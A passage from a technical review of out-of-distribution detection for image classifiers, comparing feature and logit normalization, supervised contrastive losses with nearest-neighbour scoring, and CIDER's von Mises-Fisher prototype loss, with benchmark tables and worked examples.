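| ResNet-18, normalized, 60 epochs | 92.4 | 93.8 | 87.8 | 88.1 | 92.7 |
| ResNet-50, standard, 350 epochs | 90.3 | 95.5 | 81.7 | 87.1 | 93.9 |
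| ResNet-50, standard, 100 epochs | 86.9 | 94.4 | 79.4 | 83.7 | 91.6 |
| ResNet-50, normalized, 100 epochs | 92.7 | 94.5 | 89.2 | 89.4 | 94.1 |

The normalized networks needed 17% and 29% of the standard training time. Their mean AUROC was about as good as the standard networks' or better, and their worst seeds were clearly better. The worst seed matters because someone who deploys a detector usually trains one network and has no OOD data to check whether it is a bad one.

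Normalization also lowered some of the best results. On SVHN, the best standard ResNet-50 reached 98.7%, while the best normalized one reached 95.5%. Normalization mostly improved consistency on SVHN.

Haas and colleagues also tested ResNet-18 with DDU's other modifications switched on and off, using SVHN as the OOD data. Normalization raised both the mean and the worst AUROC in all four combinations. With none of these modifications, the mean rose from 91.0% to 93.2%, so the benefit doesn't depend on them.

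### Feature length as the detection score

The 2023 method normalizes features at test time too, so its Gaussians describe directions only. A second paper, *Exploring Simple, High Quality Out-of-Distribution Detection with L2 Normalization* (Haas, Yolland and Rabus, 2024), keeps the same training but replaces the score. It scores each input by ‖h‖, its feature length before normalization, and treats short features as OOD. The method takes two extra lines of code, with no Gaussians to fit and no parameter to tune.

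They tested VGG16 (an older convolutional network), ResNet-18, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt (a newer convolutional network) and a compact vision transformer on CIFAR-10. The table gives AUROC with ‖h‖ as the score, first for standard training and then for normalized training. The normalized VGG16 and ResNet-18 trained for 60 epochs, the normalized ResNet-50 for 100, and the standard ResNets for 350.

| Network | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | ID accuracy |
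|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 82.4 → 95.8 | 84.4 → 88.4 | 92.4 → 92.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 77.8 → 97.4 | 81.0 → 88.7 | 93.7 → 92.6 |
| ResNet-50 | 85.8 → 98.6 | 77.7 → 90.4 | 93.8 → 94.1 |
| ConvNeXt | 82.1 → 88.4 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 88.2 → 89.2 |
| Compact transformer | 62.2 → 92.0 | 70.9 → 89.7 | 96.4 → 96.4 |

The transformer's FPR95 on SVHN was still 62.9% after normalization, despite an AUROC of 92.0%. For ResNet-18 it fell from 76.6% to 14.8%.

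These gains look larger than they are, because feature length is a poor score for a network trained in the standard way. The two papers used the same ResNets on CIFAR-10 and almost the same recipe, so their results can be put side by side to separate the effect of training from the effect of the score:

| Training and score | ResNet-18, SVHN | ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | ResNet-50, SVHN | ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 |
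|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, feature length | 77.8 | 81.0 | 85.8 | 77.7 |
| Standard, Gaussian density | 91.5 | 87.5 | 95.5 | 87.1 |
| Normalized, Gaussian density | 93.8 | 88.1 | 94.5 | 89.4 |
| Normalized, feature length | 97.4 | 88.7 | 98.6 | 90.4 |

Normalization gains 7.7 points on CIFAR-100 over a standard ResNet-18 scored by feature length, and 1.2 points over the same network scored with a Gaussian. Keeping the length adds about four points on SVHN and at most one on CIFAR-100. A one-point difference between two papers may be noise, but the SVHN gains are several times the spread between seeds for normalized networks.

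Results were less consistent with other training data. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, a normalized ResNet-50 trained for 150 epochs had a higher AUROC than a standard one trained for 350, at 91.1% versus 83.0% on SVHN and 77.1% versus 73.2% on CIFAR-10. With Tiny ImageNet as the ID data, normalization raised ResNet-18's AUROC on SVHN from 65.7% to 85.4% but lowered it on CIFAR-100 from 63.5% to 62.0%, and accuracy fell from 46.5% to 39.9%. ResNet-50 showed the same pattern. The appendix adds a fourth ID dataset, German traffic signs, on which feature length was no better than chance in a standard ResNet-18 but reached an AUROC of at least 93.6% in a normalized one, though all the OOD images were easy to tell from traffic signs.

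Haas and colleagues present their method as a low-compute baseline and don't claim the best results of their time. They list contrastive methods that trained longer and reached 99.5% or more on SVHN in the same CIFAR-10 setting.

### Does normalization work through collapse or against it?

The two papers by Haas and colleagues give explanations that seem to conflict. In 2023 they linked better detection to early neural collapse, but in 2024 they argued that normalization helps because it frees feature lengths from the constraints of collapse.

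The two claims are compatible because they concern different vectors. Cross-entropy acts on z, whose length is always one, so training can change only its direction, and the directions collapse sooner than in standard training. After 60 epochs, the ratio of within-class to between-class variation was 2.69 in standard ResNet-18s and 0.17 in normalized ones. The 2024 paper cites *Neural Collapse with Normalized Features*, by Yaras, Wang and colleagues, for a theoretical explanation of why constraining the length speeds up convergence. Normalized training doesn't push h, the feature vector before normalization, toward a common length. Haas and colleagues found that the lengths of CIFAR-10 features grew more varied during normalized training and less varied during standard training.

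The claims about what causes better detection are harder to reconcile. In the 2023 work, AUROC had a correlation of −0.894 with how far the class means were from equal angles, measured over 350 epochs of standard training. But both improve as any network trains, and the correlation vanished between epochs 150 and 350.

Haas and colleagues then took fifteen standard ResNet-18s at epoch 50 and trained each for 20 more epochs in two ways, once with cross-entropy and once with a loss made only of collapse measures. After two epochs, AUROC on SVHN had risen by an average of 0.038 under the collapse loss and 0.008 under cross-entropy. The gain under cross-entropy never exceeded 0.017. But nearly all the collapse-trained networks got worse after about five epochs, and no collapse measure tracked AUROC directly. The two groups also differed in batch size. The experiment thus supports moderate collapse,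 which may be why later authors have cited the work both for and against collapse.

The 2024 paper treats collapse as a problem for one signal, feature length. At the optimum of cross-entropy, all features have the same length, so length carries no information about the individual image. In standard networks, features of CIFAR-10 images, SVHN images, random noise and scrambled CIFAR-10 images had similar lengths. In normalized networks, the CIFAR-10 features were much longer on average than the others.

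One of their results fits this explanation badly. If collapse gradually erased the information in feature length, length should become a worse novelty score as standard training continues. But in standard ResNet-18s, its AUROC on SVHN rose from 65.6% after 60 epochs to 77.8% after 350, and it also rose on CIFAR-100.

The proposed explanation for normalized networks is that the gradient is perpendicular to the feature, so each update lengthens it. Updates mostly strengthen visual patterns that many training images share, so a long feature would indicate an input full of familiar patterns. Haas and colleagues tested this by grouping training images by their final feature length, and found that the longest features had also changed most during training. They measured change as the squared difference between feature vectors at successive epochs, apparently before normalization. If so, rotating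 a long vector produces a larger difference than rotating a short one by the same angle, and part of the result comes from the measure itself. They call the link between change and confidence speculative and leave its cause to later work.

Images that are harder to classify also tend to have shorter features. When Haas and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 test images into 125 groups by feature length, accuracy rose almost steadily from the shortest group to the longest. A detector based on length will therefore reject some images of known classes that the classifier is likely to get wrong. This helps catch misclassifications, but these rejections count as errors in OOD tests.

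### Scaled cosine softmax, LogitNorm and T2FNorm

Three related methods divide vectors by their lengths in the final layers. Techapanurak and colleagues (2019), in *Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity*, used cosines as logits, with a scale that the network computes for each input. LogitNorm, from *Mitigating Neural Network Overconfidence with Logit Normalization* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2022), normalizes the logit vector. *T2FNorm* (Regmi and colleagues, 2023) normalizes the features and divides them by a temperature. Haas and colleagues describe T2FNorm as a concurrent proposal of the same method as in their 2024 paper.

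| Method | Logit for class c during training | Score at test time | Feature or logit length at test time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaled cosine softmax | cos(w_c, h) / g(x) | largest cosine | discarded |
| LogitNorm | f_c / (τ‖f‖) | usual scores on the raw logits f | kept |
| T2FNorm | w_c · h / (τ‖h‖) + b_c | usual scores without the normalization | kept |

In the first row, g(x) is the exponential of a linear function of the features, standardised across the batch, so Techapanurak and colleagues don't have to choose a scale by hand. Their detection score omits g(x), which leaves no detection setting to tune on OOD data. They reported a large margin over earlier methods on a test designed to penalise such tuning. ID accuracy fell slightly, which they suggested avoiding by running a second, standard network for classification.

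LogitNorm normalizes the logit vector f, one step later than the other methods, but the effect on the features is similar. If the offsets are zero, doubling the feature vector h doubles every logit, and dividing by ‖f‖ cancels the change. The division also cancels any overall growth in the class weights, so the weights can't act as a scale and the method needs a temperature τ. Wei and colleagues proved that the loss for k classes is at least log(1 + (k−1)e^(−2/τ)), which is 0.797 for ten classes at τ = 1. The true minimum in that case is 1.42, because the correct logit in a vector of length one can exceed the average of the others by at most √(k/(k−1)), or 1.054 for ten classes. At their CIFAR-10 setting of τ = 0.04, the minimum is practically zero.

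Wei and colleagues trained a WideResNet-40-2, a convolutional network with extra-wide layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and averaged results over five seeds and six OOD datasets. They chose τ using random noise in place of OOD data. With MSP as the score, LogitNorm cut FPR95 from 49.5% to 15.7% on CIFAR-10 and from 79.8% to 58.5% on CIFAR-100. Accuracy barely changed, at 75.1% against 75.2% on CIFAR-100.

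LogitNorm still beats standard training by about 13 to 14 points when each network uses its best of the four scores tested, which is a fairer comparison because MSP is a weak score for a standard network. On CIFAR-10, the standard network's lowest FPR95 was 26.8%, with energy, and the LogitNorm network's was 13.0%, with ODIN, a score that softens the softmax and slightly alters the image. On CIFAR-100, the lowest figures were 70.7% for the standard network and 58.1% for LogitNorm. All six OOD datasets were far-OOD, and two contained resized images, whose artefacts can make detection easier. On Places365, with CIFAR-100 as the ID data, LogitNorm only reduced FPR95 from 81.1% to 80.2%.

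LogitNorm's success with MSP comes largely from logit length, as the average lengths on CIFAR-10 and SVHN show:

| Loss | CIFAR-10 (ID) | SVHN (OOD) | Average FPR95 with MSP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 12.80 | 10.91 | 49.5% |
| Cross-entropy with a penalty on logit length | 1.90 | 1.74 | 57.6% |
| LogitNorm | 1.48 | 0.49 | 15.7% |

With ten classes, a logit vector of length 1.48 allows a top probability of at most 0.35, and one of length 0.49 allows at most 0.16. Lengths of 11 to 13 allow values close to 1 for both ID and OOD inputs. A length penalty shortens ID and OOD logits almost equally, so it doesn't help the detector tell them apart. The low probabilities also leave LogitNorm badly calibrated at first. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, is 67% on CIFAR-10. Dividing the logits by one suitable temperature after training reduces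 this to 0.4%, compared with 0.7% for cross-entropy with the same correction.

Wei and colleagues also compared LogitNorm with Generalized ODIN, a 2020 method with the same cosine form as Techapanurak's. On CIFAR-10, they report an FPR95 of 15.7% for LogitNorm and 25.2% for Generalized ODIN. A cosine score ignores feature length, which may explain part of the gap. The published version of *T2FNorm* (2024) gives more direct evidence for keeping length when scoring. Regmi and colleagues found that skipping normalization at that stage contributed much of their method's gain, and that the method worked with several post-hoc scores.

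The comparison between LogitNorm and feature-length scoring is less clear. Haas and colleagues reran LogitNorm on ResNet-18 with DDU's network changes. It reached 97.1% on SVHN and 91.0% on CIFAR-100, against 97.4% and 88.7% for their own 60-epoch method. LogitNorm was also more accurate, at 94.4% against 92.6%. Normalizing the logits therefore did better than normalizing the features on near-OOD images (CIFAR-100), but one network and one ID dataset are little evidence for a general rule.

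*Enhancing Out-of-Distribution Detection with Extended Logit Normalization* (2025) reports that LogitNorm training makes features collapse, and proposes an added term that makes the loss depend on distances between features. The term has no settings to tune and improved results with a wide range of post-hoc scores. Wei and colleagues had already cited a 2021 study by Kornblith and others, in which logit normalization and cosine softmax raised accuracy on ImageNet but made the features less useful for other tasks.

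In networks trained in the standard way, by contrast, discarding feature length can improve detection. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) traced the Mahalanobis score's uneven performance across ImageNet-scale models to feature lengths, which vary so much in some models that the features no longer fit the Gaussian shape the score assumes. Normalizing the features after training improved the score consistently across 44 models. The evidence that length is a useful signal in networks trained with normalization comes from smaller datasets, since Haas and colleagues tested on nothing larger than Tiny ImageNet and Wei and colleagues on nothing larger than CIFAR-100.

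## How do label-based contrastive losses and nearest-neighbour scores work together?

Unlike normalized cross-entropy, the supervised contrastive (SupCon) loss trains only the features and not a final classification layer, so a detector has to use the features, for example with the nearest-neighbour (KNN) score. In 2022, SupCon with KNN reached an average FPR95 of 11% on the usual CIFAR-10 tests, compared with 58% for the MSP baseline. The gain comes partly from the loss, partly from the score, and probably partly from a longer training schedule.

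### The loss and its ingredients

Khosla, Teterwak and colleagues (2020), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning*, compute the loss in four steps.

1. Take N labelled images and make two random alterations of each, such as crops or colour changes. The batch now holds 2N "views".
2. Pass each view through the encoder, the main network, and normalize the resulting feature vector (2,048 numbers in a ResNet-50).
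3. Pass that vector through a projection head and normalize its 128 outputs. The result is z_i.
4. For each view i, called the anchor, count every other view with the same label as a positive and every view with a different label as a negative.

The loss for anchor i is

L_i = −(1/|P(i)|) Σ_{p∈P(i)} log [ exp(z_i·z_p/τ) / Σ_{a≠i} exp(z_i·z_a/τ) ],

where P(i) is the set of positives, |P(i)| is their number, and a runs over all the other views in the batch. The training loss sums L_i over all 2N anchors. After training, Khosla and colleagues discard the projection head and fit a linear classifier to the encoder's features.

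The denominator includes the positives as well as the negatives, so the loss can't reach zero when an anchor has several positives. If a class has collapsed to one point and the negatives are far away, each positive has an equal share of the softmax and the loss is log |P(i)|.

Labels change the loss only for anchors that have another image of the same class in the batch. In a random batch of 1,024 images, a CIFAR-10 anchor has about 100 classmates besides its own second view, but an ImageNet-1K anchor has about one. Roughly a third of the ImageNet anchors have none, so their loss is the same as the unsupervised one. This is one reason to train with very large batches. Khosla and colleagues used up to 6,144 images.

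### Four vectors by hand

Suppose a batch contains two views each of one dog image and one cat image, and the projections are two-dimensional: dog 1 = (1, 0), dog 2 = (0.6, 0.8), cat 1 = (0, 1) and cat 2 = (−1, 0). Dog 2 is badly placed because its cosine similarity is higher with cat 1 (0.8) than with dog 1 (0.6).

With τ = 0.5 and dog 2 as the anchor, the three exponentials are exp(0.6/0.5) = 3.32 for dog 1, exp(0.8/0.5) = 4.95 for cat 1 and exp(−0.6/0.5) = 0.30 for cat 2. They add up to 8.57. Dog 1's share is 3.32/8.57 = 0.387, and the loss is −log 0.387 = 0.949. The same calculation for every anchor, at two temperatures, gives:

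| Anchor | Cosine with its positive | Cosines with its negatives | Loss, τ = 0.5 | Loss, τ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 | 0.6 | 0, −1 | 0.294 | 0.002 |
| Dog 2 | 0.6 | 0.8, −0.6 | 0.949 | 2.127 |
| Cat 1 | 0 | 0, 0.8 | 1.939 | 8.001 |
| Cat 2 | 0 | −1, −0.6 | 0.362 | 0.003 |

Cat 1 accounts for 55% of the total loss at τ = 0.5 and 79% at τ = 0.1. At the lower temperature, the two anchors whose positive is closer than any negative add almost nothing to the loss. Cat 2 is one of them because both dogs are farther from it than cat 1 is, even though the two cat views are still at right angles to each other.

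In this batch each anchor's only positive is its own second view, so SupCon equals the unsupervised loss. If the second image were another dog, the unsupervised loss would still push the two images apart, but SupCon would pull all four views together.

### Why hard pairs dominate the gradient

Let w_i be the output of the projection head before normalization, and let S_ia be the share of the softmax that view a takes for anchor i (0.387 for dog 1 above). Khosla and colleagues derive the gradient of L_i with respect to w_i:

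(1/(τ‖w_i‖)) [ Σ_p (S_ip − 1/|P(i)|) (z_p − (z_i·z_p) z_i) + Σ_n S_in (z_n − (z_i·z_n) z_i) ].

Here p runs over the positives and n over the negatives. The vector z_p − (z_i·z_p) z_i is the part of z_p at right angles to the anchor, and its length is the sine of the angle between them. Each view's influence is therefore a softmax weight multiplied by a sine. For dog 2 at τ = 0.5, leaving out the common factor in front:

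| Other view | Weight | Sine | Influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog 1 (positive) | 0.613 | 0.8 | 0.490, towards |
| Cat 1 (negative) | 0.578 | 0.6 | 0.347, away |
| Cat 2 (negative) | 0.035 | 0.8 | 0.028, away |

Cat 1 pushes dog 2 twelve times as hard as cat 2 does, almost entirely because of its softmax weight. Positives follow the same pattern. The two cat views are at right angles, and the pull between them is 0.856 when cat 1 is the anchor. When dog 1 is the anchor, the pull towards dog 2 is only 0.204. A positive that already coincides with the anchor exerts no pull because the sine of the angle between them is zero. Earlier losses that compared one positive with one negative needed a separate procedure to find hard examples, but SupCon does not.

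Khosla and colleagues' argument treats a hard negative as one whose cosine with the anchor is near 0, so it doesn't cover negatives that nearly or exactly coincide with the anchor. A negative exactly on the anchor has the largest softmax weight, but the sine of the angle between them is zero, so it does not push the anchor away. The gradient is strongest for negatives that are close to the anchor but distinct from it.

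Khosla and colleagues found that averaging over the positives inside the logarithm, rather than outside it, lowered ImageNet accuracy from 78.7% to 67.4%. They attribute this to a gradient more easily biased by the particular positives in a batch. For example, suppose an anchor has two positives with cosines 0.9 and 0.1, and τ = 0.1. The inside version gives over 99.9% of its pull to the positive that is already close, so one nearby positive is enough. The formula above, which averages outside the logarithm, pulls the distant positive with a weight of about 0.5 and even pushes the near one away. This evens out the distances within the class, so only this version puts steady pressure on the whole class to become compact.

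On ResNet-50, SupCon was more accurate than cross-entropy on CIFAR-10 (96.0% against 95.0%), CIFAR-100 (76.5% against 75.3%) and ImageNet (78.7% against 78.2%). Khosla and colleagues did not test novelty detection.

### Contrastive training as a source of detectors

The first detection results came from adding a contrastive term to an ordinary classifier's loss. Winkens and colleagues (2020) trained on cross-entropy plus α times an unsupervised contrastive loss, then used a Mahalanobis score. Sehwag, Chiang and Mittal (2021), in *SSD*, point out that α needs tuning and that Winkens and colleagues chose the value that gave the best OOD detection. Winkens and colleagues also proposed the confusion log probability, which measures how hard an OOD dataset is. According to *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022), an ensemble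 of classifiers estimates the probability of mistaking each OOD image for a known class, and the measure is the logarithm of the average probability. High values indicate near-OOD data.

Contrastive training normally treats every altered copy of an image as a positive, but *CSI* (Tack, Mo and colleagues, 2020) also rotates each image by 90°, 180° and 270° and treats the rotated copies as negatives. The network therefore has to separate familiar images from slightly wrong versions of them. A small extra classifier learns to predict the rotation. To choose the transformation, Tack and colleagues trained a plain contrastive network and measured how well it distinguished images altered by each candidate from the originals. Rotation was the easiest to detect, with an AUROC of 85.2%.

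In one test, a network was trained on a single CIFAR-10 class without labels, and the other nine classes were treated as novel. Plain contrastive training had a mean AUROC of 87.9%. Adding rotated images as positives lowered it to 76.5%, while the full method, which uses them as negatives, raised it to 94.3%. The best transformation depends on the data. Texture photographs look much the same when rotated, so rotation made detection worse on them, and adding noise worked better.

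CSI also has a version for labelled data that treats each combination of class and rotation as a separate class, which gives 40 classes for CIFAR-10. Tack and colleagues compared it with SupCon and cross-entropy on a ResNet-18, using MSP as the score throughout. With CIFAR-10 as the ID data, replacing cross-entropy with SupCon raised AUROC from 88.6% to 97.3% on SVHN and from 85.8% to 88.6% on CIFAR-100. CSI reached 97.9% and 92.2% when its predictions were averaged over the four rotations, which takes four times the computation per image. When the ID data were 30 ImageNet classes, SupCon did worse than cross-entropy on five of eight OOD datasets, and both averaged about 90%. That comparison used a single training run, but it is an early sign that SupCon's advantage on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to other data, at least with a softmax score.

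SSD needs neither class labels nor tuning. Sehwag and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with an unsupervised contrastive loss, normalized the encoder's features and fitted a single Gaussian to all of them. They chose Mahalanobis distance over Euclidean distance because Euclidean distance depends mostly on the directions in which training features vary most, and those directions are the worst at separating CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100. SSD+ uses labels by training with a supervised contrastive loss instead. The formula in their paper has the average inside the logarithm, the version that did worse in the ImageNet test above. The table gives AUROC in per cent from their comparison, with the ID dataset named first.

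| Training and score | CIFAR-10 / CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 / SVHN | CIFAR-100 / CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 / SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy, MSP | 89.8 | 95.9 | 78.0 | 78.9 |
| Cross-entropy, Mahalanobis | 90.5 | 99.4 | 55.3 | 94.5 |
| SSD (no labels) | 90.6 | 99.6 | 69.6 | 94.9 |
| Winkens and colleagues | 92.9 | 99.5 | 78.3 | 95.6 |
| SSD+ | 93.4 | 99.9 | 78.3 | 98.2 |

SSD+ beats Winkens and colleagues by 0.8 points on average, with a network a quarter as wide. However, its 78.3% with CIFAR-100 as ID comes from a softmax classifier trained on top of the features. With its own Mahalanobis score, SSD+ reached 72.1% there, which would lower its average to 90.9%, below the 91.6% of Winkens and colleagues. MSP on a cross-entropy network already reached 78.0% on the same pair. When each network uses its better score, SupCon therefore improves near-OOD detection with CIFAR-10 as the ID data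 but gives almost no gain with CIFAR-100.

A single Gaussian can also miss novel inputs. If the classes have collapsed to a simplex, every unit vector in the space that the class centres span has the same Mahalanobis distance from the overall mean, so the unit vector midway between the dog and cat centres gets the same score as the dog centre. The score can only reject inputs that lie outside that space, as the OOD images in Ben Ammar and colleagues' experiments did on average.

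### The nearest-neighbour score, step by step

A distance to individual training features does reject the midpoint, because no training image lies there. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, turn this into a detector:

1. Pass every training image through the finished network and normalize its feature vector.
2. Store these vectors. The labels are not needed.
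3. Normalize the feature z* of a new input and compute its distance to every stored vector.
4. Sort the distances and take the k-th smallest, r_k. The score is −r_k.
5. Accept the input if −r_k ≥ λ, the usual threshold.

"Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors" calls its method KNN when the network is trained with cross-entropy and KNN+ when it is trained with SupCon. The paper presents this as the first demonstration that nearest-neighbour distance works for out-of-distribution detection. CSI's unsupervised score was already similar, since it multiplies the cosine similarity between the test image and its nearest training image (k = 1) by the length of the test image's feature vector.

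On a sphere in m dimensions, the density of training features around z* is roughly k/(c·n·r_k^(m−1)), where n is the number of stored vectors and c is a constant, so a smaller distance r_k means a higher density. Sun and colleagues prove that thresholding r_k gives the same decisions as the best possible rule based on this density estimate. The proof assumes that OOD features are spread evenly over the regions where ID features are rare, so it does not cover novel images whose features fall inside a known cluster.

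The nearest-neighbour score needs normalized features. On the SupCon ImageNet network, normalization lowered average FPR95 by 61 points, which puts the unnormalized score at about 99.5%, worse than random rejection. ID features tend to be longer than OOD features, and long vectors can be far apart even when they point in the same direction. For example, two dog features that point the same way with lengths 20 and 12 are 8 apart, while an OOD feature of length 3 at right angles to a training feature of length 6 is only 6.7 away from it. After normalization, the distances are 0 and 1.41. Haas and colleagues use feature length as a score by itself, but including it in the distance makes the nearest-neighbour score less reliable.

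Sun and colleagues chose k from ten values between 1 and 5,000, using a validation procedure from earlier work that doesn't use the test OOD data. This gave k = 50 for CIFAR-10, 200 for CIFAR-100 and 1,000 for ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, so k is 1% of a class, compared with 40% for CIFAR-100 and most of a class for ImageNet. When k is a large share of a class, the distance to the k-th neighbour, r_k, is roughly the distance to the far side of the nearest cluster, so the score behaves more like a distance to a class than to a neighbour. Averaging the distances to the first k neighbours worked about as well as using r_k alone.

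Storing the features of ImageNet's 1.28 million training images, at 2,048 four-byte numbers per image, takes about 10 GB. Keeping a random 1% of them and reducing k to 10 raised the average FPR95 of KNN+ only from 38.5% to 39.2%. Classifying an image and computing MSP took 7.04 milliseconds. KNN took 10.31 milliseconds with the full set and 7.04 with 1% of it, while Mahalanobis took 35.83.

### Which layer should the detector read?

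SSD and KNN+ score the encoder's features, whereas CSI's unsupervised score uses the projection head's output, on which the contrastive loss acts. When Sun and colleagues compared the two layers in their SupCon ImageNet network, the encoder's features gave a lower FPR95 on every OOD dataset. They suggest that the projection head, with 128 outputs instead of the encoder's 2,048, preserves less information. The loss also directly pulls the head's outputs for the same class together, so differences within a class are more likely to be lost there.

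The collapse theorems cover only the projection output, where SupCon directly tightens the clusters. KNN+ detects novelty better when it scores the features before the projection head, where the clusters can be looser. Its results therefore support SupCon as a way to train an encoder, but they are weaker evidence that the tightest possible clusters are best for detection.

### How much comes from the score and how much from the loss?

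Sun and colleagues report both scores on both kinds of network, so we can separate the effect of the training loss from the effect of the score. The table shows average FPR95 over five far-OOD datasets for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and over four OOD datasets for a ResNet-50 on ImageNet.

| Score | CIFAR-10, cross-entropy | CIFAR-10, SupCon | ImageNet, cross-entropy | ImageNet, SupCon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
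| Mahalanobis | 37.94 | 16.52 | 87.43 | 63.24 |
| KNN | 29.15 | 11.07 | 54.68 | 38.47 |

On CIFAR-10, changing the score from Mahalanobis to KNN gains 8.8 points with cross-entropy and 5.5 with SupCon. Changing the loss from cross-entropy to SupCon gains 21.4 points under Mahalanobis and 18.1 under KNN, so most of the improvement comes with the change of network. On ImageNet, changing the score helps more. It gains 32.8 points with cross-entropy and 24.8 with SupCon, while changing the loss gains 24.2 under Mahalanobis and 16.2 under KNN.

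Much of KNN's gain on ImageNet comes from the weakness of the Mahalanobis score it is compared with. Sun and colleagues attribute this weakness to the assumption that each class is Gaussian, and describe SSD+ as fitting one Gaussian per class. Sehwag and colleagues fitted a single Gaussian to all classes, so the row labelled Mahalanobis may not represent their method. KNN's advantage on ImageNet nearly vanishes against better scores for the same cross-entropy network. Its FPR95 is 54.7%, against 56.5% for ODIN, and its AUROC is 84.4%, below the energy score's 86.2%. KNN beats ODIN only on Textures, where its FPR95 is 10.9% against ODIN's 50.2%. ODIN is better by 8 to 12 points on iNaturalist, SUN and Places. Nearest-neighbour distance is clearly the best choice on ImageNet only after SupCon training, which lowers its FPR95 to 30.2% on iNaturalist and 49.0% on SUN.

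It is uncertain how much of the improvement comes from the loss, because the networks also differ in other ways. On CIFAR-10, the cross-entropy network trained for 100 epochs, while the SupCon network trained for 500 with two views of every image. On ImageNet, the cross-entropy network had an accuracy of 75.1%, while Khosla and colleagues had reached 77.6% with their own cross-entropy ResNet-50. Training for more epochs may not be enough to close such a gap. When Khosla and colleagues trained with cross-entropy for 1,400 epochs, their ImageNet accuracy fell to 77.0%, though they did not measure detection.

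Sehwag and colleagues trained with both losses for 500 epochs, which makes their comparison cleaner. With a Mahalanobis score and CIFAR-10 as the ID data, AUROC on CIFAR-100 rose from 90.6% with cross-entropy to 93.4% with SupCon. Unsupervised contrastive training also reached 90.6%, so the 2.8-point gain came from the labels. With CIFAR-100 as the ID data, unsupervised contrastive training scored 14 points higher than cross-entropy under Mahalanobis, and labels added another 2.5.

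The architecture can matter as much as the loss. A vision transformer fine-tuned on ImageNet with plain cross-entropy and scored with KNN had an average FPR95 of 38.0% on the same four datasets, about the same as the SupCon ResNet-50. Gains on far-OOD data also don't predict gains on near-OOD data. When a CIFAR-10 network was tested with CIFAR-100 as the unknowns, KNN+ accepted 38.8% of them, compared with an average of 11.1% on the far-OOD datasets. Sun and colleagues mention that CIDER, a loss with explicit prototypes, separates ID from OOD inputs better than SupCon.

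*Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) trains a SupCon ResNet-50 in the shared benchmark OpenOOD. It selects the checkpoint by the accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier and omits every score that needs logits, because the network has no classification head. Cross-entropy can therefore use whichever kind of score works better for it, while SupCon can use only feature scores. The temperature is 0.5, whereas Khosla and colleagues and Sun and colleagues used 0.1. In the four-vector batch, that change cuts the loss of the worst anchor from 8.0 to 1.9 and lets the well-placed anchors contribute noticeably to training. Because the recipes differ, SupCon results under this one would not by themselves confirm or contradict the 2022 figures.

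## How does CIDER tighten classes and spread their centres?

CIDER (compactness and dispersion regularized learning), which Ming and colleagues released in 2022 and published at ICLR in 2023, represents each class with a prototype vector and trains the network on two losses at once. The compactness loss pulls each feature towards the prototype of its class, and the dispersion loss pushes the prototypes apart. The supervised contrastive loss, by contrast, compares images only with other images in the same batch, so it has no prototypes and no term that measures the distance between classes.

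### The von Mises-Fisher distribution

The compactness loss comes from a probability model of where the features of a class lie on the sphere. The von Mises-Fisher (vMF) distribution is the counterpart of a round Gaussian for vectors of length one. Its density at a point z is

p(z; μ, κ) = Z(κ) exp(κ μ·z),

where μ is the mean direction, κ is the concentration, and Z(κ) is a constant that makes the total probability one. The density depends only on the angle between z and μ and is highest at μ itself. At κ = 0 every direction is equally likely, and a larger κ gives a tighter cluster. On an ordinary sphere in three dimensions, half of the points lie within 64° of μ at κ = 1, within 21° at κ = 10 and within 7° at κ = 100.

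The same κ gives a much looser cluster in higher dimensions. In 128 dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to μ, so keeping points near μ requires a far larger κ. At κ = 10, the average cosine with μ is only about 0.08, an angle of a little over 85°.

### From the likelihood to the compactness loss

Suppose the features of each class c follow a vMF distribution around a prototype μ_c, all classes share one κ, and all classes are equally common. Bayes' rule then gives the probability that a feature z belongs to class c:

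P(c | z) = Z(κ) exp(κ μ_c·z) / Σ_j Z(κ) exp(κ μ_j·z).

The constant Z(κ) is the same for every class, so it cancels. With τ = 1/κ, what remains is a softmax over cosines:

P(c | z) = exp(μ_c·z/τ) / Σ_j exp(μ_j·z/τ).

The best network under this model gives the correct labels the highest possible probability. Taking the negative logarithm and summing over the features z_i, with labels y_i, gives the compactness loss:

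L_comp = −Σ_i log [ exp(z_i·μ_{y_i}/τ) / Σ_j exp(z_i·μ_j/τ) ].

CIDER's compactness loss has the same formula as normalized softmax, with prototypes in place of learned class weights, and it was not new in 2022. Hasnat, Bohné and colleagues had derived a loss for face verification from a mixture of vMF distributions in *von Mises-Fisher Mixture Model-based Deep learning* (2017), also to compact each class and move different classes apart. *Crystal Loss and Quality Pooling for Unconstrained Face Verification and Recognition* (2018) links a scaled softmax to the vMF distribution in the same way, with κ as the scale factor. CIDER added the dispersion loss and used the two losses together for novelty detection. Ming and colleagues name a 2022 method by Du and others as the closest earlier work because it shapes the features of detected objects into vMF distributions, though it has no dispersion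 term.

The vMF model describes the trained features poorly. CIDER uses τ = 0.1, so κ = 10, which in 128 dimensions would place typical features more than 85° from their prototype. On CIFAR-10, Ming and colleagues measured an average angle of about 21°, which would require a κ of roughly 890. The mismatch doesn't harm training, because the loss fits only the probability of the label given the features, not their density.

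The softmax can give a novel input a high probability of belonging to a known class. With ten classes, for example, a novel feature that is 60° from the dog prototype and at right angles to the other nine gets a 94% probability of being a dog, although it lies far outside the dog cluster. CIDER therefore uses these probabilities only for training, and scores inputs by their distance to the training features.

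### How hard the loss keeps pulling

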